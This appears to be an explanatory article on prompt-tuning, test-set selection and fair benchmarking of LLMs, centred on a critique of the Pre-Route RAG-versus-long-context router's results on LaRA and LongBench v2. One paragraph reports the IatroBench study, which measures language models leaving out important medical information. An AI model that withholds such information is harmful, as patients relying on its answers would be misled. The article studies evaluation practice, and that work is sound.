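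| Truncation | Input limit and which part to delete | Remove or restore the evidence |
| Answer parser | How the program finds the answer, and what counts as invalid | Turn formatting errors into wrong answers, or the reverse |
| Judge | Model, prompt and marking scale | Change the scores without changing any answers |
| Metric | Formula, exclusions and treatment of empty replies | Change which method wins |

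A company can update a model without changing its public name. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded the exact version of each model and used a program that stopped if a reply came from any other version. Even a fixed version can give different answers to the same prompt. NAAIMES notes that outputs vary at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because providers process requests in batches.

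The record should state how empty replies are treated, as *IatroBench* (2026) shows. The benchmark tests whether models leave out important medical information, and its registered plan excluded empty replies. In the actual analysis, the researchers gave GPT-5.2's empty replies an omission score of 4 and analysed single responses instead of averages for each scenario. Under the registered rules, five of the six models met the test for harmful omission and GPT-5.2 narrowly missed it (p = 0.08). Preregistration didn't prevent these changes, but readers can see them because the researchers published a table comparing the plan with what they did.

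The judge's prompt matters as much as its model. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used five paraphrases of a judging prompt to grade four models' answers to SQuAD v2 questions. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18, which means that two paraphrases agreed on the order of about 59 per cent of model pairs on average. Some of this may be because models of similar quality change places easily, but a developer who could pick the paraphrase after seeing the results could still decide which model came first.

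### Why freezing works, and what it leaves

Let *V* be the winning prompt's validation score, *μ*<sub>dev</sub> its true accuracy on questions like the development data, and *μ*<sub>OOD</sub> its true accuracy on the other benchmark. The total loss has two parts:

$$V - \mu_{\text{OOD}} = (V - \mu_{\text{dev}}) + (\mu_{\text{dev}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}})$$

The first part is the luck that helped the prompt get chosen. The in-domain test measures this part fairly because the developer didn't use the test questions to choose the prompt, so chance is as likely to lower its test score as to raise it. The second part comes from the change of data. No in-domain test can measure it, however carefully the developer froze the prompt, because the test questions share the development data's patterns. For example, if "why" signals a reasoning question in the training set, it does so in the test set too.

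Suppose a router chooses correctly on 76 per cent of validation questions, 72 per cent of in-domain test questions and 63 per cent of OOD test questions. About 4 points of the drop come from selection and 9 from the change in data. Comparing against an untuned baseline can show how much of the 9 points comes from harder questions.

If the developer now adds a rule to the prompt that raises the OOD score from 63 to 67 per cent, the OOD benchmark has become development data. A fair test of the new prompt requires a third benchmark.

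Freezing a bad prompt also doesn't improve it. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) used automatic optimisers that had no access to the test questions. For MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the optimisers had only 35 training and 35 validation examples. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5 per cent on the test with one optimiser's prompt and 64.7 per cent with the ordinary prompt. The protocol did reveal that the optimised prompt was a bad choice.

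### Five hard cases

Even under a frozen-prompt protocol, information about the test set can reach a developer through papers that analysed the whole benchmark. A developer who never opens the test set may still read the LaRA paper, whose results cover all 2,326 questions, including any the developer later sets aside for testing. Chen and colleagues, for instance, derived their router's guidelines from earlier studies before finalising them on LaRA's training set. The leak is probably small for a broad rule. Leaving out a fifth of LaRA's comparison questions, for example, would be unlikely to reverse full reading's large lead on them. A rule based on one of the paper's worked examples is riskier, since that example may be in the test set. An OOD test avoids the problem unless the guidance also came from papers about the OOD benchmark.

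Freezing the prompt does not prevent selection across projects that share a test set. Suppose ten teams each freeze a router and run it once on the same 478 questions. If all the routers are equally good, the best published score will be about 3 points too high, just as if one developer had tried ten prompts. Every team has followed the protocol, but readers who remember only the winner are selecting on the test set. Later teams may also copy the winner's method.

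A frozen prompt doesn't stop a team from choosing its OOD benchmark after seeing the results. The team can run the prompt on five benchmarks and report only the best result. If the method has no real advantage and is equally likely to come out ahead or behind on each, the chance that it leads on at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. Naming the OOD benchmark in the frozen file prevents this, provided the team hasn't already tested the method on it.

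Freezing the router's prompt does not prevent contamination of the answer model, which may have memorised some answers in training. When it has, it will probably be right with either RAG or full reading. The scores then tie and the ideal label is RAG, so contamination can make a router that favours RAG look better than it would on unfamiliar documents. The no-document test can show how often this might happen.

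Freezing prompts does not prevent a developer from comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues found in *Optimization before Evaluation* that optimising the prompt separately for each model greatly changed the final ranking of models. Prompt tuning can affect comparisons between methods in the same way. If a developer works for a month on a new router's prompt but runs Self-Route with its original 2024 prompt, the difference in scores partly reflects that month of work. A fair comparison tunes both prompts on the same development questions, with the same number of attempts, and then freezes them. Results with Self-Route's original prompt are still worth reporting because they show what a user would get from the published method.

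### Can one fixed prompt be fair to every model?

A benchmark's single prompt may suit one model better than another by accident. Aali and colleagues tested this on HELM, a suite that normally gives every model the same prompt. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods, and the ranking changed on five of the benchmarks when each model was scored with its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1 to 76.3 with the standard prompt, but Claude led 80.6 to 78.4 when each model had its best prompt.

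Aali and colleagues picked each model's best prompt by its test score, which a frozen-prompt protocol forbids, but this made little difference here. The average over all the models and benchmarks was 60.5 with the standard prompt, 66.2 when every model was told to reason step by step, and about 66.6 with each model's best prompt. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the models reason. Claude also led o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro, by 79.7 to 76.2, when both were told to reason step by step. The original lead of 0.8 points was well inside the margin of error, so the first ranking was uncertain.

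Prompt choice also affects embedding models, which RAG systems use for search. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 prompts per dataset. When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model used its best prompts and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first. The second comparison is an upper limit, since no developer controls every competitor's prompt on a public leaderboard, though the writer of a paper often does.

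Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent when they scored it by the probability it assigned to each option. When an LLM judge scored its answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. On NarrativeQA, replacing word matching with a judge raised the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts from 0.59 to 0.87, according to their results table (their text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59). That comparison covered only four models.

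This is good evidence against blaming the models for every change in score, but an average can be steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 NarrativeQA questions. Only 66 per cent of the questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect under the 12 prompts. This matters a good deal for a router, because one changed answer can change a question's ideal label. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that LLM judges are also sensitive to wording, so using one moves some of the problem to the judge's prompt.

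The best reply to the objection is to freeze several prompts and report all their results. A developer could write five paraphrases before the test, then publish the average, lowest and highest scores. The blog post *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* passes on a similar idea, which is to report results for both the final prompt and a language model's paraphrase of it. If the score falls sharply with the paraphrase, the original wording was probably lucky.

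Testing several router prompts is cheap because the tester generates the RAG and full-reading answers once, and each new prompt only changes which of the two is used. Chen and colleagues estimate that one decision by a large router costs about $0.001, so testing five prompts on all 503 LongBench v2 questions would cost under $3. But the same stored answers also let a developer cheaply try hundreds of prompts on the test set without anyone else knowing.

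Different models may also need different prompts. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier findings that the best templates don't carry over even between models of the same family. NAAIMES therefore recommends always scoring answers the same way, but choosing whether to match the prompts based on the purpose of the test. A tester can tune a prompt for each model to find out what each one can do, but has to keep a particular router prompt fixed to find out whether it works across models.

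### Hidden tests, new questions and preregistration

Readers usually can't detect tuning on the test set from the published prompt. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* describes two prompts deliberately tuned on the same ten planning tasks, one for success and one for failure. A plain request to plan step by step solved 30 per cent of the tasks, while a prompt asking the model to narrate a story solved 80 per cent. With only ten tasks, some of that gap may be luck, but few reviewers would have guessed which prompt was better. Several safeguards are meant to make such tuning harder to do or easier to detect.

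| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Unnoticed changes to the plan after the results | Trying prompts on a public test before registering |
| Hidden test set | Reading the questions or training on them | Learning from the scores of repeated attempts |
| New questions | Contamination and reuse, until the questions spread | Differences in difficulty between versions |

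Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, as in a medical trial. LongBench v2 is already public, so a developer could try 20 prompts on it and then register the best one. Disclosing what happened before registration partly addresses this problem. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) does so for one experiment, with three training runs before the freeze and ten after it.

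Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter remedy in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher registers the whole procedure, including rules for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model to be released, so nobody can have tuned the prompt on that model before registration.

They tested the idea with 11 set-ups on 20 models, using tasks with known answers. In one task, the models had to spot AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, so there were none to find. A set-up counted as misleading if it labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written. When a set-up misled on one model, it stopped misleading on the next in 73.9 per cent of cases and still misled in the rest.

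The success rate for their other task, comparing the calories in two days of meals, was 72.7 per cent, but this is weaker evidence. The true rate was 50 per cent and the threshold was 53 per cent on 100 pairs, so random guessing would miss the threshold 69 per cent of the time, close to the reported success rate. A router's developer would face another difficulty. A new answer model changes the ideal labels, so a prompt that fails on the next model may have been overfitted, or it may have been right for the old one.

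Hidden tests keep developers from seeing the questions. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began one such programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which runs models on unseen data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks involve images, so it doesn't yet cover long documents. A hidden test also has to limit the number of attempts, because a developer who submits 20 prompts and keeps the best gets the same selection effect as one who can read every question.

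Regularly writing new questions deals with contamination and with other teams' reuse of the old ones. This is slow and expensive for natural documents, as it was for LongBench v2, and cheap only for synthetic tests. Researchers also have to rerun older methods on each new set, because a higher score might only mean that the new questions are easier.

No common standard defines a frozen prompt. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES's guidance from July comes closest because it calls for separate tuning data and detailed records, but it is for outside evaluators, who have less to gain from a good result than a developer testing a new method. One paper may use "frozen" for the wording of a prompt and another for the whole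 system, including the judge. Readers can learn little from the word unless the paper also states which parts its developers fixed, when they fixed them and which test results they had already seen.

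## What happened when a router developed on LaRA was tested on LongBench v2?

Chen and colleagues call their router Pre-Route because it chooses between RAG and full reading (LC) before any search. They finalised its prompt using LaRA, then tested the router on LongBench v2. In all 12 answer-model settings on LaRA, their main version both gave better answers and used full reading less than Self-Route, which tries RAG first. On LongBench v2, it did both in only two settings.

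### How Pre-Route chooses

The router is a language model that reads a short description of the job instead of the document itself. The prompt contains the question, the type of task, and the document's title, type, length and opening lines. It also names the answer model, states whether the document fits in that model's window, and lists the retrieval settings, such as the chunk size and the number of passages. All this averages 1,205 tokens. The router then works through six steps:

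1. Identify the type of question and the type of document.
2. Judge whether the relevant information is likely to be in one place or scattered.
3. Check whether the document fits in the window.
4. Decide whether a keyword search could find the answer, or whether the question needs several parts of the text put together.
5. Consider the answer model, since a small model may handle long texts badly even if its window is large.
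6. Compare the cost and speed of the two methods.

It finishes with a short reflection and a decision, for which the prompt gives three rules:

- Choose RAG if the two methods seem equally suitable or the difference in quality is uncertain.
- Choose LC only if the document fits and the question needs a synthesis that a search would probably miss.
- Choose RAG if the document doesn't fit, if a search is likely to find the exact passage, or if cost matters and quality is similar.

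One LaRA question is whether a research paper discussed a certain neural-network technique for language tasks. The retrieved passages made clear that it didn't. Self-Route treated "not discussed" as "unanswerable" and went on to read the full text (LC), while Pre-Route chose RAG because the abstract is usually enough to answer such a question. Both methods answered correctly. For the question about why Stella "repeatedly" thinks her father will kill Miles, Pre-Route chose LC because "repeatedly" suggests that the evidence is spread over several scenes.

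### The distilled router

A large router writes about 650 tokens of reasoning per question, which costs more than Self-Route's first step. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small router, based on Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate a large one. They used two large models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, to generate reasoning and decisions for LaRA's training questions. They kept only the examples whose decision matched the ideal label (LC if it scores strictly higher than RAG, otherwise RAG) and trained the small model on both the reasoning and the decision. Each decision then cost about $0.00016, a fifth as much as Self-Route's first step.

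Without this training, the small router often chose LC unnecessarily. This accounted for 74.3 per cent of its errors on questions that the large router got right. With Qwen3-8B as the answer model, training reduced the small router's LC rate on LaRA from 34.0 to 21.5 per cent, and the answer score rose slightly, from 3.12 to 3.16 out of 4.

### The split and the frozen prompt

Chen and colleagues used 70 per cent of LaRA for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. The test set has 478 questions: 155 on location, 126 on reasoning, 72 on comparison and 125 on hallucination detection.

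The researchers derived the guidelines from earlier studies and finalised them on the training set. They report that "the test set remained unseen during prompt construction" and that they ran the analyses after freezing the prompts and models. They used the same Pre-Route prompt for every router and answer model.

LongBench v2 differs from LaRA in its documents, task categories, answer format (four options instead of free answers) and scoring (right or wrong instead of 1 to 4 points). Chen and colleagues used all 503 of its questions.

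### Results with Qwen3-235B

The table shows the results when Qwen3-235B writes the answers. Qwen3 models can reason at length before replying, a mode called thinking, but here the model replies directly. The main version of Pre-Route uses the same model as its router, also without thinking.

| Method | LaRA score (1–4) | LaRA LC rate | LaRA route accuracy | LongBench v2 score (0–1) | LongBench v2 LC rate | LongBench v2 route accuracy, as published |
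|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always RAG | 3.32 | 0% | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0% | 0.46 |
| Always LC | 3.46 | 100% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41.1% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 57.2% | 0.46 |
| Pre-Route (Qwen3-235B) | 3.47 | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 39.0% | 0.62 |
| Pre-Route (DeepSeek-R1) | 3.39 | 14.2% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 25.3% | 0.72 |

On LaRA, Pre-Route matched the quality of full reading while using it for fewer than a third of the questions. On LongBench v2 it scored 3 points more than Self-Route and sent about 92 fewer questions to full reading. If *p* is the LC rate, the average cost of a question is

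$$C = C_{\text{route}} + p\,C_{\text{LC}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{RAG}}$$

Self-Route's first step already includes the RAG answer, so its cost has no separate charge for that answer. At Chen and colleagues' prices, a question about a 100,000-token document costs about $0.0168 with Self-Route and $0.0125 with Pre-Route, about a quarter less.

With this answer model, about 45 per cent of the distilled router's lead over Self-Route on LaRA, weighted by the number of questions, came from hallucination detection, a question type that LongBench v2 doesn't have. The router led by 0.15 points on those questions, 0.09 on reasoning and 0.08 on location, and trailed by 0.01 on comparison. Its lead also varied by document type, from 0.16 on research papers and 0.14 on financial reports to 0.01 on novels.

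### Route accuracies that contradict the definition

Some of the route accuracies published for LongBench v2 can't be correct under Chen and colleagues' definition of the ideal choice. When answers are only right or wrong, LC is ideal only if full reading gets the question right and RAG gets it wrong. The route accuracy of always picking LC is the share of questions on which LC is ideal, so it can't exceed the share that full reading answers correctly. With Qwen3-1.7B as the answer model, however, that route accuracy is 0.33, while full reading answered 0.29 of the questions correctly. With Qwen3-235B, the figures are 0.54 and 0.47. Five of the 12 settings exceed this limit.

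The distilled router's figures are inconsistent in a different way. A router that sends 6.8 per cent of the questions to LC makes the same choice as "always RAG" on the rest, so its route accuracy can be at most 6.8 points higher. With Qwen3-1.7B, "always RAG" has a route accuracy of 0.67, so the router's can be at most about 0.74, but the published figure is 0.84.

A stricter limit compares route accuracy *A* with the answer score *S*. Each question that a router rightly moves from RAG to LC adds one correct choice and one correct answer. Each question that it wrongly moves removes one correct choice and at most one correct answer. So

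$$A_{\text{router}} - A_{\text{RAG}} \le S_{\text{router}} - S_{\text{RAG}}$$

In the main comparison, Pre-Route's route accuracy is 0.16 higher than that of always picking RAG, but its answer score is only 0.03 higher. On 503 questions, that would mean about 80 more correct routing choices but only about 15 more correct answers. If the team generated new answers for each method, that could explain a small gap between the two counts, but not one this large.

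Leaving out ties wouldn't explain the figures either. With Qwen3-8B, full reading (LC) scored 0.40 and RAG scored 0.36, so LC would be ideal on more than half of the questions that weren't ties, but the published share is 0.33.

The LaRA figures are mostly consistent with the definition, but two of them, both with DeepSeek-R1 as the router, exceed the limit set by the LC rate by 1 to 2 points. The comparisons below use answer scores and LC rates.

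### All 12 settings on LongBench v2

The next table covers every answer model, with Qwen3-235B without thinking as the Pre-Route router. RAG supplied seven passages.

| Answer model | Always RAG | Always LC | Self-Route | Pre-Route | Self-Route LC rate | Pre-Route LC rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 31.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26.0% | 39.1% |
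| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 22.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 28.6% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 29.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 40.6% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 57.2% | 39.0% |
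| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 46.6% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 49.7% | 39.1% |

Pre-Route scored higher than Self-Route in eight of the 12 settings, the same in two and lower in two. But it sent more questions to full reading in eight of the 12. Chen and colleagues' description of "substantially low LC [long-context] usage" fits Qwen3-235B and Qwen-Max, but not most of the smaller models.

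Nearly all the differences in score are within sampling error. A score of 0.49 on 503 questions has a 95 per cent margin of about 4.4 points. Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. With 50 such questions, the margin on the difference is about 2.8 points, and with 100 it is about 3.9. Pre-Route's 3-point lead with Qwen3-235B is therefore borderline, and leads of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues report a significant reduction in the LC rate on LongBench v2, but they report no significance test for the answer scores.

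Pre-Route did worst with Qwen3-30B in thinking mode, where it scored 8 points (about 40 questions) below full reading. With DeepSeek-R1 as the router, it scored 0.25, which was also below Self-Route's 0.28. This setting may have a technical fault, because RAG scored 0.24, slightly below random guessing, while the same model without thinking scored 0.42. Scores would be this low if many replies didn't contain a readable answer choice, and no router could have predicted that from the prompt.

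The LC rates suggest that the part of the guidelines that adapts routing to the answer model didn't carry over to LongBench v2. On LaRA, the main version of Pre-Route chose LC for 4.7 per cent of the questions with Qwen3-1.7B and 33.8 per cent with Qwen3-30B. On LongBench v2 it chose LC for between 31 and 40 per cent with every model, including the smallest, which scored 5 points lower with LC than with RAG.

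The distilled router still chose between RAG and LC, sending 6.8 per cent of the questions to LC for Qwen3-1.7B and between 19 and 24 per cent for the 4B and 8B models. In these six settings it scored as well as Self-Route or up to 2 points better, and it used less full reading in five of them. This is fair evidence that its reduction in full reading transfers to new data. But always picking RAG scored within a point of the router in all six settings and required no full reading.

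DeepSeek-R1 as a router also saved more than the main version. It sent an average of 24 per cent of the questions to LC, compared with 35 per cent for Self-Route. Its answer score was higher than Self-Route's in five settings, lower in five and equal in two.

Chen and colleagues attribute Self-Route's better performance on LongBench v2 to the scoring. On LaRA, Self-Route lost points whenever it accepted a partial answer from the retrieved passages. LongBench v2 is multiple-choice, so partial understanding can be enough to pick the right option. This is plausible, but LongBench v2 also has no unanswerable questions, which could explain just as much of the difference. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the benchmarks differ in both respects.

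### Five, seven or ten passages

The main LongBench v2 results use seven retrieved passages, compared with five for LaRA. Chen and colleagues give the results for five and ten passages in an appendix. The table compares the same Pre-Route router with Self-Route across the 12 answer-model settings.

| Passages | Pre-Route higher, equal, lower | Average lead | Average LC rate, Pre-Route | Average LC rate, Self-Route |
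|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 1, 7 | 0.1 points | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 7 | 8, 2, 2 | 0.7 points | 37.3% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 6, 3, 3 | 0.9 points | 37.9% | 31.7% |

With five passages, the setting used on LaRA, Pre-Route scored below Self-Route more often than above it. Tiny differences can change these counts, and even the score for always picking LC, which involves no retrieval, moved by up to a point between the tables. Pre-Route's average lead is close to zero in all three rows, so the answer scores look somewhat better in the main table than in the full set of results.

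The result with Qwen3-235B is steadier. Pre-Route led by 2, 3 and 3 points with five, seven and ten passages, and its LC rate was 16 to 24 points lower each time. All three tests use the same questions, so they aren't independent confirmations.

RAG gets stronger with more passages, so a good router should then choose full reading less often. Self-Route does this automatically, because the answer model writes "unanswerable" less often when it has more text. Pre-Route's LC rate hardly changed, although its prompt states the number of passages. Chen and colleagues present the distilled router's similar stability as robustness, but it also suggests that the routers made little use of the passage count.

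### What the parts of the prompt contribute

Chen and colleagues removed one part of the prompt at a time. The full prompt scored 3.38 with an LC rate of 20.7 per cent. Removing the decision rules left the score unchanged but raised the LC rate to 45.3 per cent, so the rules save money without improving the answers. Removing any one of the six steps lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.07, and some of these losses are too small to show that every step is needed. Removing the first step, for instance, lowered the score by 0.05 but halved the LC rate.

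The rule of choosing RAG in doubtful cases suits LaRA, where RAG is the ideal choice for 60 to 82 per cent of the questions, depending on the answer model. The rule is less suitable where reading the full text has a clear advantage, as it did on LongBench v2 with Qwen3-235B in thinking mode.

Another test reduced the information about the document. The table gives LaRA scores and LC rates with Qwen3-235B as the router.

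| Information in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 answers | Qwen3-235B answers, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length and opening lines only | 3.42, 20.3% | 3.39, 23.0% |
| Missing details guessed by Qwen3-1.7B | 3.45, 20.6% | 3.44, 23.2% |
| All details | 3.47, 27.2% | 3.43, 27.2% |
| Self-Route, for comparison | 3.36, 31.4% | 3.34, 33.9% |

Pre-Route beat Self-Route even with the least information, so it doesn't depend entirely on LaRA's labels. But its lead fell by nearly half, from 0.11 to 0.06 with DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.09 to 0.05 with Qwen3-235B. The prompt's task field may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues don't list the field's values, but they mention four classes of task in another experiment, and LaRA has four tasks. A label for hallucination detection would be a strong hint to choose RAG. The researchers ran this test only on LaRA, so it doesn't show how well the router works on LongBench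 v2 when details are missing.

They also trained two standard classifiers, a decision tree and a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote), on LaRA's document length, question length and category labels. Averaged over three answer models, route accuracy was 0.57 for the decision tree, 0.64 for the random forest and 0.71 for the distilled router. Always picking RAG would have a route accuracy between 0.63 and 0.67 for these models, so neither classifier clearly beats a constant choice, which makes them weak baselines. The distilled router's answer score in this comparison, 3.26, is about 0.1 lower than its results elsewhere imply, so the set-up was probably different.

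Chen and colleagues say that the classifiers struggle on LongBench v2 because its categories don't exist in LaRA, but they publish no scores for this. Their explanation makes sense for the labels, since a decision tree that has learned a rule for "novel" can't apply it to "code repository", while a language model can read the new label and reason about it. A classifier that used only the two lengths would have been a fairer comparison, because both benchmarks include them.

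Chen and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that language models already have a "latent" ability to route, which the guidelines bring out. When asked for a direct choice, the router was right 53 per cent of the time. When they sampled eight choices, at least one was right 87 per cent of the time. But with only two options, eight random guesses would include the right one more than 99 per cent of the time, so the increase is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. The gain on a single attempt, from 53 to 70 per cent with the guidelines, is more informative.

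They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the ideal label from the numbers inside the router. With Qwen3-1.7B as the router and Qwen3-235B as the answer model, the probe was right 62.5 per cent of the time with the guidelines and 52.1 per cent without them. Always guessing RAG would be right on 66 per cent of LaRA's test questions when Qwen3-235B answers without thinking, and on 60 per cent when it answers with thinking, so the probe may have found very little information about the ideal label.

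### How fair the comparison was

The LaRA test set may share documents with the training set, since Chen and colleagues don't say whether their stratified split kept all the questions about a document in the same set. Li and colleagues divided each long document into ten segments when they wrote location questions, so one document probably supplies many questions. The distilled router, which was trained on titles and opening lines, could have learned which method suits a particular document. This could inflate its results on LaRA but not on LongBench v2.

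The guidelines also draw on studies that analysed all of LaRA, including the questions later set aside for testing. Step 5, for example, matches Li and colleagues' finding that weaker models gain most from RAG. Five of the nine researchers behind Pre-Route also co-wrote the LaRA paper, so they knew its results well. Other guidelines resemble the analysis in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, which used the first LongBench and attributed RAG's failures to questions that need several steps, are too general, are long and complex, or depend on something the text only implies. These are broad principles, so they probably gave Pre-Route only a small advantage on LaRA's test set. LongBench v2 is a cleaner test in this respect, but Chen and colleagues' statement about unseen data covers only LaRA, and they don't say whether they tried earlier versions of the prompt on LongBench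 v2.

The tables also list seven versions of Pre-Route but only one of Self-Route, and highlight the two best results for each answer model, so some version of Pre-Route will often come out ahead by luck. Even so, Chen and colleagues' claim that Pre-Route beat Self-Route's answer score in every LaRA setting doesn't hold for every version. With Qwen-Max as the answer model, Pre-Route with DeepSeek-R1 as the router scored 3.24 and Self-Route scored 3.28.

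Self-Route used its original 2024 prompts, while Pre-Route's prompt was developed on LaRA. The LaRA version of Self-Route's prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer. That could lower its score on a scale that rewards complete answers, and might help explain why Self-Route scored below both fixed methods in four of the 12 LaRA settings. LongBench v2 doesn't penalise short replies, which is another possible reason why Pre-Route's lead shrank there. The published prompts don't include those used for the ordinary RAG and LC answers, so the size of this effect is unclear.

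Self-Route's retrieval could also have been tuned. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* found that retrieving one passage was cheaper than the default five on some datasets, and encouraged other researchers to try different numbers. A later router, described in *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), monitors the answer model's uncertainty and switches to reading the full text when it exceeds a threshold tuned on a validation set. Tuning such a threshold, or a new wording for Self-Route, on LaRA's training questions and then freezing it would have allowed Pre-Route to be compared with a similarly prepared baseline.
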